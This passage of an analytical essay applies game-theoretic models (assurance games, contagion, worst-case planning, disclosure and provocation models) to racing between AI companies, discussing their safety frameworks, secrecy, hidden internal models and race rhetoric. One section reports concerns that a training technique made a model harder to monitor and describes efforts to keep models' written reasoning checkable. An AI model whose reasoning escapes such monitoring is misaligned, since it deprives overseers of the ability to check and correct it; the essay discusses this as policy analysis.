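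The model probably exaggerates the danger of contagion among AI firms because it assumes that racing costs a firm the same whether or not its rival races. A second racer could well make disaster more likely. If a mutual race cost each firm 1.5 times as much as racing alone, the process with costs from 0 to 10 would stop at about 36 percent.

The reasoning also takes many rounds to reach the more reluctant firms. A firm with a cost of 5 joins the race only in the seventh round, and a firm with a cost of 9 in the twenty-second. Few executives would follow an argument about their rivals' fears that far. They may not need to, because a firm that sees more of its competitors racing each year can reach the same conclusion from experience.

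Contagion requires distrust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that A's cost is 6, while B's could be anything from 0 to 10. The 10 percent chance that B is a hardliner would make A race only if A's cost were below 1.9, so A can hold back. B knows this, so it can hold back too unless it is a hardliner. Making one firm's preferences common knowledge can therefore be enough to let both hold back.

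### Accurate beliefs and mistaken ones

Jervis thought that arms spirals occur partly because the people in them do not understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players understand their situation fully and still race. They even know the exact odds that a rival is a hardliner, which the misperception thesis says firms overestimate. Baliga and Sjöström also show that even costless messages between the players can sometimes prevent the race, which they could not do in a prisoner's dilemma.

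To see what mistaken beliefs would add, suppose each firm thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of being a hardliner, but judges the costs of other firms correctly. The results depend on which firms there are.

| Actual firms | Racing if beliefs are accurate | Racing if each firm puts the chance of a hardliner at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% hardliners, the rest with costs from 1 to 10 | 100% | 100% |
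| 5% hardliners, the rest with costs from 1 to 20 | 9% | 34% |
| 5% hardliners, the rest with costs from 5 to 10 | 5% | 100% |

In the last row, the misperception thesis is entirely right. Restraint is possible as long as firms believe the chance of a hardliner is below 44 percent, but above that level they all race. In the middle row, the thesis is partly right, because the error nearly quadruples the number of racers, but firms with costs above 10 still hold back. In the first row, the error makes no difference, so correcting it wouldn't either. A survey that found AI executives too pessimistic about each other would therefore not be enough to show that better information would slow them down. The survey would also have to measure how strongly each firm preferred restraint, and especially whether many were close to being hardliners.

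### Planning for the worst case

The firms in these examples weigh each outcome by its probability. A firm that plans for the worst case instead picks the choice whose worst result is least bad. In the original assurance game, the worst result of restraint is 0 and the worst result of racing is 2, so this firm races. Its trust threshold is in effect 100 percent, since only evidence that rules out the rival racing would change its choice. If the rival is 95 percent likely to hold back, restraint is worth 3.8 on average and racing 2.95, so the firm gives up 0.85 to protect itself against a 5 percent chance that the rival races.

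Planning for the worst also affects firms that do not do it. With costs spread from 0 to 20, half of worst-case planners race, compared with 9 percent of expected-case planners. If a quarter of firms plan for the worst and the others know it, the share of the others that race rises from 9 to 16 percent. These firms still plan for the expected case, but their rivals are now more likely to race.

The best-known defence of worst-case planning comes from offensive realism, a school of international relations whose leading proponent is John Mearsheimer. It holds that no higher authority exists to rescue a state that has misjudged its neighbour. States cannot be certain of each other's intentions, which may also change later, and a state that trusts wrongly may not survive. Two states that want only security may therefore be unable to cooperate. Hobbes had argued similarly that because some people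 enjoy conquest for its own sake, those who would be content with modest limits could not survive for long by defence alone.

Most of this worst-case reasoning can be restated as expected-value reasoning with a very low S, the payoff for restraint against a racer. If S is −100 in the original assurance game, a firm needs to be 99 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Offensive realists add that nobody can estimate a rival's intentions to within a percentage point, especially years ahead. Defensive realists such as Glaser answer that two security seekers who recognise each other as such should find it easy to cooperate, and that uncertainty alone does not lead to such dire results.

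American AI companies need such insurance less than states do, because they are subject to courts and a government and have less to lose by falling behind. Their worst case is also harder to identify. For a state that arms, the worst result is usually an expensive arms race, which is still better than defeat. For an AI firm that races, the worst result may be losing control of its own system, which could be as bad as anything a rival might do. A firm that assumes the worst about its rivals but not about its own technology is being inconsistently cautious, and avoiding the worst outcome would not clearly require it to race.

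### Doubt about which game it is

Firms may also be unsure whether racing while others hold back would benefit them, because this depends on how dangerous the technology is. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models this kind of doubt with two countries that are in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether military technology favours attack. Each country has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the technology and cannot see the other's estimate. In one large class of such games, both countries always defect, even when their estimates strongly suggest a stag hunt.

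For AI firms, let s measure how dangerous it is to race alone. If s is zero or less, a firm benefits from racing alone, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If s is positive, they are in the original assurance game, in which a firm will hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Each firm's estimate of s may be wrong by up to 1 in either direction.

A firm with a very low estimate knows it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races. If firms showed restraint at some higher estimates, there would be a lowest estimate at which any firm did. A firm with exactly that estimate would think its rival's estimate equally likely to be lower or higher, and a rival with a lower estimate would race. The firm would therefore put the chance of its rival's restraint at no more than one half, which is below the two thirds needed for restraint, so it would race too.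 This contradicts the assumption that it shows restraint, so no firm shows restraint at any estimate.

A firm whose estimate is 6 knows that s is at least 5, so it is certain that the firms are in an assurance game. It also knows that its rival's estimate is at least 4, which makes the rival certain of the same thing. But a rival with an estimate of 4 would think the firm's estimate might be as low as 2. A firm with an estimate of 2 would think the rival's might be as low as 0, and a rival with an estimate of 0 could not rule out a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms know they are in an assurance game, and each knows that the other knows it, but in the model they still race because this is not common knowledge.

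Acharya and Ramsay treat such chains of reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others see them, and don't expect leaders to actually think them through. They conclude that offensive realism is logically sound, but they don't fully endorse it, because their model can't show when its assumptions hold. They think the assumptions fit the First World War, when governments were unsure how much advantage attacking gave, but not the Second, which Germany wanted to fight for gain.

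The result also depends on a trust threshold above one half. If the threshold is one third, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final version of the AI race, a firm at the lowest estimate can accept an even chance that its rival will race. Acharya and Ramsay give an example with that threshold in which countries cooperate once their estimates clearly indicate a stag hunt.

In their model, Baliga and Sjöström treat each side's costs as unrelated to the other's, but the danger of advanced AI is largely a single fact that all the firms are trying to estimate. If being left behind is bad enough to put the trust threshold above one half, each firm could become privately convinced that racing is dangerous and still not slow down.

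### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their systems become more capable. Some frameworks let a company apply weaker safeguards, or go ahead when it would otherwise pause, because of what its rivals do. Companies use these clauses to prepare for a hardliner, a rival that would race even if everyone else held back, although there may be no such rival.

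Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But Anthropic noted in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

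Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

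An appendix sets out Anthropic's commitments for particular circumstances. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it.

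By contrast, OpenAI announced in April 2025 that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

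OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify its Astra model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Astra also shows why a company might want such a clause. OpenAI now requires monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of training its most capable models with reinforcement learning, and a rival that skipped this would have a real advantage. OpenAI imposed the requirement anyway, so having the clause has not stopped it from adopting expensive safeguards on its own.

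### Whether the clauses reassure or alarm

Anthropic's appendix is better evidence than its chief executive's public statements of whether the company would hold back if its rivals were certain to do the same. A company that promises to delay while it has a clear lead, and to match careful rivals, is saying that it prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T). Rivals who believed the promise should worry less that Anthropic is a hardliner.

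Competitors have reasons to doubt Anthropic's promises. Anthropic promises to match its rivals' precautions against catastrophe, which is not quite the same as matching their pace. It can also change the policy with its board's approval, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. A competitor could reasonably conclude that the new promises will last only as long as Anthropic finds them workable.

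The appendix also makes no commitment for the case where fear of a hardliner matters most, when a rival is close and Anthropic cannot tell how careful it is. Its two commitments apply only if Anthropic is sure that no rival is close, or sure that every close rival is careful. The standard of strong evidence about every rival is hard to meet, because small doubts about each one add up. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but competitors can't count on that.

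An unconditional promise to hold back would do more to stop racing from spreading, if other firms believed it. In the model, the spread stops when some firms would hold back even against a racer. Anthropic's earlier policy came closer than its present one to making it such a firm, although the footnote gave it a way out. The company argues that a real hardliner would then pull ahead of it. That objection is serious, but it leaves out the old promise's effect on firms that merely feared a hardliner.

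OpenAI's clause probably alarms competitors more. Suppose Anthropic thinks that OpenAI and three other firms each have a 5 percent chance of being hardliners. If OpenAI kept its safeguards whatever others did, Anthropic would need to worry only about the 5 percent chance that OpenAI was a hardliner. If OpenAI would loosen its safeguards whenever one of the other three released a reckless system, the chance of it loosening them would rise to about 18.5 percent. OpenAI's intentions are the same in both cases, but in the second its behaviour depends on the least careful company in the industry.

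Some features of the clause limit this effect. It applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, so OpenAI cannot invoke it on mere suspicion. OpenAI also promises to announce any change, so rivals would not have to guess, and to stay more protective than the offender, which sets a minimum standard, though a low one. A company with no such clause might lower its standards under pressure anyway and tell nobody. The clause may therefore be mildly reassuring compared with silence, though it is alarming compared with a firm promise that everyone believes.

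Anthropic has since gone further than its policy required. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company said on 30 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic did not make the pause conditional on what competitors did. Like Meta's delay to Muse, the pause applied to releases rather than training, so competitors learn more from it about Anthropic's willingness to give up sales than about the growth of its capabilities.

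*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a way for caution to spread. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the model, losing recruits this way raises a firm's cost of racing. The increase need not be large to matter, since raising the highest possible cost from 10 to 11 cut the share of firms that race from all to half. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and the practices that appeal to recruits may not be the ones that slow a company down.

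## How secrecy keeps false beliefs alive

A firm that fears hardliners could lose that fear by watching its rivals hold back. But AI companies see little of each other apart from released models, published policies and the occasional leak, so a false belief about a rival can last for years with nothing to contradict it.

### Three things a firm can hide

A firm can hide how capable its models are, how much it spends on safety, and what it would do if its rivals slowed down. People often call disclosing any of these "transparency", but rivals would learn something different from each. Capability shows who is ahead. Safety spending gives some idea of how seriously a firm takes the danger, which affects whether it prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T). The misperception thesis is about this preference, and a firm's plans show it most directly.

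A firm can reveal one of these without the others. If OpenAI published test results for its best internal model, Anthropic would still not know what OpenAI would do during a pause. Other firms can learn something about Anthropic's plans from its promise to delay while it has a clear lead, but they can't learn from it whether Anthropic has such a lead.

### Why hidden restraint earns no restraint in return

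Suppose firm A slows its training and tells nobody. It can go on releasing models it trained earlier, so firm B notices no change and has no reason to revise its opinion of A. If B already thought there was more than a one-third chance that A was a hardliner, B keeps racing. In the original assurance game, A then gets 0 for holding back, when it could have had 2 by racing. A can foresee this, so it has little reason to hold back.

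Silence can even make B more suspicious. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is a hardliner, and expects A to be holding back if it isn't. If B thinks a firm that was holding back would have had a 50 percent chance of proving it by now, the lack of proof raises B's suspicion to 33 percent. If B puts that chance at 80 percent, its suspicion rises to 56 percent. B's suspicion stays at 20 percent only if B thinks no firm could have proved its restraint. A may have kept quiet to protect trade secrets, but B underestimates how many innocent reasons A could have, as Acheson did with the Soviet Union.

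A firm that can't see its rivals' pace has to rely on its general opinion of them. An industry insider quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. As in the spiral model, each firm's racing then seems to confirm the others' fears.

Secrecy also makes racing alone more rewarding. Fudenberg and Koh showed that a mutual slowdown can fail if firms take too long to deploy their internal models, since deployment reveals them. The longest workable lag depends on the danger. Suppose, for example, that developing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow by 60 percent a year and its rival's shrink by 40 percent, that safety research can keep pace with development at half speed, and that firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year. If the danger is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the paper's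 formulas give these limits.

| Chance of disaster per year while capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which mutual pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 14% | 15 months |
| 18% | 35 months |
| 26% or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

In the middle rows, a longer lag can end a slowdown between firms that judge each other perfectly. The limits are probably too strict, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. If training and internal use were dangerous too, a cheating firm would run risks for months before it earned anything.

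*Racing to Ruin* has a similar result for firms that stop development permanently. If news of a stop travels too slowly, neither firm may ever stop, even though each would stop if the other did. But Fudenberg and Koh found that faster news can also do harm, because a firm then loses little by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped. When firms trust each other moderately, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it.

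### What the firms kept hidden in 2026

The firms' largest secret is their internal models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders have seen some of what these models can do. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with a version of Claude that the company had not released. But rivals can't tell from a proof how soon the next model is coming.

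Staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Reserving them would deprive competitors of releases, which are their main evidence of each other's progress.

Sometimes a company describes a hidden model itself. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which it reported was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff were using the model heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. The company said it routinely trained exploratory models it did not intend to release.

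Heavy internal use carries its own risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each gain in capability. A firm can take both risks without its rivals knowing.

Companies also hide restraint. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, to allow for more security. This is closer to restraint in the simple games than any delayed release is, because it slowed the training itself. But competitors could learn of the delay only from the spokesperson's remark to a journalist, which left out which model was delayed and for how long, so they had no opportunity to match it.

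OpenAI was more open about slowing down Astra, announcing in August that it was delaying the model's release because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It released Astra a few weeks later, and within days it announced the mathematical result from a stronger, unreleased model. Competitors had seen a short delay to one product, while work on more powerful systems had evidently continued.

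Training methods are also secret, and leaks about them can do more damage than either silence or full disclosure. On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the concern that it made the model harder to monitor. At the time, OpenAI's Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which largely means keeping their written reasoning honest enough for people to check. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the article undermined this work. A company that reads a partial account of a rival's faster but less monitorable design may feel that it has to adopt one too, even though it can't check whether the account is true.

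### The dismissals at OpenAI

Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs at OpenAI around the beginning of October. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

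OpenAI rejects this account. It said a thorough investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach.

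Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. The three also deny leaking to The Information. In their letter, they say policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of clear policies. The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish details about former employees, and the employees have an obvious interest in how people see their conduct.

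Whichever account is true, the dispute affects what rivals can learn. Employees who don't know what they may tell outsiders will probably tell them less, and so withhold even harmless facts that would have reassured a competitor. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that these agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

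### Honest reasons for secrecy

A company that wants mutual restraint still has good reasons to keep secrets, such as preventing theft. Details of a model's design and location could help a thief, and a stolen model could end up with a developer that takes fewer precautions. Anthropic's delay to pre-training was meant to improve security.

Another reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) supports this caution with a model in which releasing AI capabilities to everyone produces a race where nobody gains an advantage, while a temporary gap in capability improves welfare. In the model, protection depends on the size of the gap, not on the level of capability that everyone shares. The capability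 figures behind this result are weak evidence because they come from a panel of language models asked to interpret benchmark scores.

Companies also keep secrets to stay in business. Training methods cost much more to discover than to copy, so a firm that published them would be paying for its competitors' research. In September both OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking investors, who might have reacted badly if the companies had spoken frankly about unsolved safety problems. Antitrust law gives firms another reason not to discuss future plans with each other.

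A hardliner would give the same reasons for secrecy. Nearly every AI company would be secretive whatever its intentions, so a rival should treat secrecy as very weak evidence of bad ones.

### When openness about capability makes a race worse

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams racing to build the first powerful AI could be safer if they knew less about each other's abilities. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

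A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to all of them. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, ability matters more than skipping precautions, because a team can gain at most one point by abandoning them all.

The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams.

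| Enmity (e) | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing both teams' capabilities is dangerous when the teams are close. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and has a safety level of s. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − 0.3, and winning would then be worth about s − 0.3. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the follower will try to overtake if s is above 0.3/e. If e is 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay in front, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

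A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether a rival is close behind. If its capability is high, it will probably win, so it can be careful. If its capability is low, it takes large risks, but it wins only when the other team is weak too. When µ is 2, two weak teams are less common than two closely matched ones, so private knowledge is safer than public knowledge. In the last row of the table, both teams are always weak, and private knowledge is more dangerous. Public knowledge is safer there because a team that can see it has a sufficient lead takes more care.

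Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a state with a performance lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race and e is now the mathematical constant. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99 percent chance when m is 50.

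They found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive and enmity is high. In the example they plot, public knowledge is safer when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is below about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Two states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners if luck will largely decide the race, so as m falls, their caution increases faster than that of states that know only their own capability. States that know they are far apart have little reason to compete in either model.

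The paper gives historical examples of this. Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, so it gave its delayed satellite programme new priority and launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a similar race. The model predicts the opposite when the gap is wide, because secrecy lets a state that is far ahead imagine that it is behind, as in the missile gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

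It is uncertain whether the leading AI companies meet the conditions. They appear to be close in capability, which makes openness riskier. If AI systems soon speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few months could also be decisive. But the companies already know roughly where they stand from public releases, so further disclosure would change less than it does in the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests that people who learn they are behind take more risks, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment did not vary how much the players could see.

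Both models also assume that close rivals want to exploit each other. Take two equally capable teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, both at full safety, with enmity (e) at 0.5. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.75. If one team cut its safety to 0.99, it would be certain to win and its expected payoff would rise to 0.99. Racing alone beats mutual restraint, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger of openness is therefore clearest for firms that really are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the misperception thesis does not apply to them.

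Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably than Armstrong does because the firms in their pacing model can react to each other. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and use information only to decide how hard to compete. In the pacing model, a firm can use information to catch a rival that breaks a slowdown. To do that, it needs to know whether the rival is speeding up, but it may not need to know exactly how capable the rival's best model is.

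### What a rival would need to know

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, every team knows its rivals' enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. The misperception thesis says that AI firms get something like this wrong. Suppose, in Armstrong's model, that both teams' enmity is 0.5 but each thinks the other's is 1. With µ at 2 and both capabilities public, the leader chooses its safety level based on what it believes about the follower, so the risk of disaster is 42 percent. If the leader knew the truth, the risk would be 23 percent. Hiding the teams' capabilities without correcting the false belief would also reduce the risk to about 23 percent, but the teams could no longer see each other's progress. Doing both would reduce it to 19 percent.

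Evidence changes a firm's opinion of its rival only to the extent that one kind of firm is more likely to produce it than the other. Suppose Google DeepMind thinks that OpenAI is 50 percent likely to be a hardliner. Learning that OpenAI has a very strong internal model should barely change that estimate, because a hardliner and a firm racing out of fear would both build one. If a firm that wanted mutual restraint were twice as likely as a hardliner to spend heavily on safety, learning of such spending would lower the estimate to 33 percent, which is only just low enough for restraint in the original assurance game. Safety spending is ambiguous because a hardliner also needs to control its systems, and companies can label ordinary product work as safety.

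Reliable evidence of OpenAI's plans could change the estimate much more. If internal records showed that it intended to match a rival's slowdown, and a firm that wanted restraint were nine times as likely to have such records as one that did not, the estimate would fall to 10 percent. These ratios are guesses, but they are probably in the right order. Companies can easily invent or change plans, so a record of what a company did when it could have pressed ahead would be more convincing than a statement of what it would do.

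The legitimate reasons for secrecy apply least to this kind of information. A thief or an attacker could do little with knowledge of how a company responded to a competitor's delay, although it might reveal some commercial strategy. Anthropic could probably have told its rivals when it delayed pre-training, for how long and why, without disclosing anything useful about the model.

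## How talk of a race changes what firms do

AI companies know little about each other's plans, so they rely partly on what executives, officials and journalists say about the industry. Those people often say it is in a race. If a firm believes them and speeds up, its rivals then face a competitor that really is racing.

### How a prediction of a race can come true

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton 1948) gave this pattern its name. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Merton's main example is an invented bank that is solvent, but some depositors hear a rumour that it isn't. They withdraw their money, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. Merton thought wars could start in a similar way, when two nations believe war is inevitable and keep responding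 to each other's "defensive" moves.

Suppose two AI firms are in the original assurance game and each thinks the other is 75 percent likely to hold back. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so both hold back. A prominent person then falsely announces that a race has begun, and each firm lowers its estimate to 60 percent. Both now speed up, and each takes the other's speed as confirmation of the race. The false announcement has caused the race it described, and each firm gets 2 instead of 4.

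This chain can break in several places. The firms may distrust the speaker and keep their estimates at 75 percent. They may believe the speaker but hold back anyway, because falling behind would not hurt them much. If the payoff from holding back against a racer (S) were 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold would be one third, and a firm whose estimate was 60 percent would have no reason to speed up. Even after a race has started, a firm may recognise that its rival sped up out of fear and look for a way to slow down together.

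Merton doubted that hearing the truth rids people of false beliefs, so he preferred measures that stop fear from leading to action. His example was federal deposit insurance, which left depositors with no reason to panic. American bank suspensions averaged 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929, but 28 a year in the twelve years after the insurance and other banking laws came in. The economy also recovered in those years, so insurance probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

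Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved don't realise that their own belief produced the result. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a convention. By the same standard, two firms that race, each knowing that both are only afraid, are stuck in a bad convention. Their race is a self-fulfilling prophecy if each takes the other's speed as evidence that it wanted to race all along. The misperception thesis attributes this mistake to AI firms.

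### What the word "race" does

Talk of a race can lead firms to expect their rivals to race, suggest how people in their position behave, help attract money and staff, and serve as an argument to governments.

A firm should treat talk of a race as a prediction of what its rivals will do only if the speaker knows something the firm doesn't. It learns something from a journalist who discovers that a rival has doubled its order for chips, but almost nothing from a politician who repeats that the industry is in a race. But a firm may have to respond even to empty talk if it thinks its rivals believe what is being said.

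A cue can change behaviour without conveying any news about a rival. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played under a name that suggested a stock market and half under one that suggested a community (the "Wall Street Game" and the "Community Game" for the Americans). The rules and payoffs were identical. About two thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one third in the Wall Street Game.

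People who knew the players had predicted how they would behave, but they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. The players' reputations did not predict who cooperated and who defected. AI executives who judge a rival by its leader's character could be making the same mistake.

Players who cared only about their own points should have defected under either name. Many presumably also cared about fairness and were willing to cooperate with a cooperator, so they were playing something closer to an assurance game. The name may have changed what they expected others to do. A player with a trust threshold of one half would be right to cooperate if two thirds of the others did and to defect if only one third did, so the expectations created by each name would have led to behaviour that confirmed them. The name could also have changed what players wanted, by suggesting that the point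 was to make money. The cooperation rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), written for law teachers, describes players of the Community Game as quick to agree to cooperate and less likely to break their agreements. Most players of the Wall Street Game ended with fewer points. The effect on AI executives is probably weaker, because they know far more about their rivals than strangers in a laboratory know about each other.

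Talk of a race also brings in money and staff. A company that says it is competing for an enormous prize gives investors a reason to pay now and researchers a reason to join now. In the contagion model, this lowers the company's cost of racing and moves it closer to being a hardliner, even if nobody's opinion of a rival has changed. Correcting false beliefs later would not undo this, because the company would still have the money and the staff.

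A claim to be winning can come true in the same way. Biggs describes a fraud in Boston in which Charles Ponzi paid early investors with later investors' money. By January 1920, Ponzi's agent had found 17 investors. In July, about 20,000 people invested, largely because earlier investors had received the promised returns. Ponzi's scheme had to collapse because it produced nothing. But an AI company that attracts investment by falsely claiming to be ahead can spend the money on computing power, which could make the claim permanently true.

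Governments are the remaining audience for talk of a race. An official who believes that a foreign rival is racing may relax safety rules or subsidise domestic firms, and the rival can then cite this as evidence of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They thought the rhetoric alone could crowd out careful discussion of how to develop AI safely and help start a race in which developers cut corners. They suggested describing AI development as a shared project instead.

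Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where he argued that American claims of a race with China to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China was trying to win one, and that acting on those claims could start the race. Chinese policy may have changed since then, but a change alone would not show that the claims were right, because China could have been responding to them.

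### How an outsider can start a race with words

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) add an outsider to their earlier model, in which each firm (a country in the original) has a hidden cost of racing. This provocateur knows firm A's cost and wants A to race and firm B to hold back. The provocateur can only make a public statement, which costs nothing, and everyone knows what the provocateur wants. Even so, B does worse in the model if it ignores the statement.

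The provocateur gains from speaking only if the statement makes A race. If A's cost of racing is very low, A will race anyway, and speaking would only alarm B. If A's cost is very high, nothing will make it race. The provocateur therefore speaks only when A's cost is in between. When B hears the statement, it infers that A is about to race, so B races too unless its own cost is very high. A expects this response, so it races.

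In the earlier example, where costs run from 0 to 20 and about 9 percent of firms race, the paper's formulas give these results.

| | No provocateur | Provocateur stays silent | Provocateur speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races if its cost is below | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| B races if its cost is below | 1.8 | 2.1 | 10 |
| Chance that B races | 9% | 10% | 50% |

The provocateur speaks in about 18 percent of cases. With a provocateur present, the chance that both firms hold back falls from 83 to 65 percent, and the chance that both race rises from under 1 percent to 10 percent. Silence also does slight harm, because B infers from it that A isn't one of the hesitant firms that a statement would have tipped into racing, and so is somewhat more likely to be a hardliner. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a provocateur makes both A and B worse off whatever their costs are, even if A is itself a hardliner.

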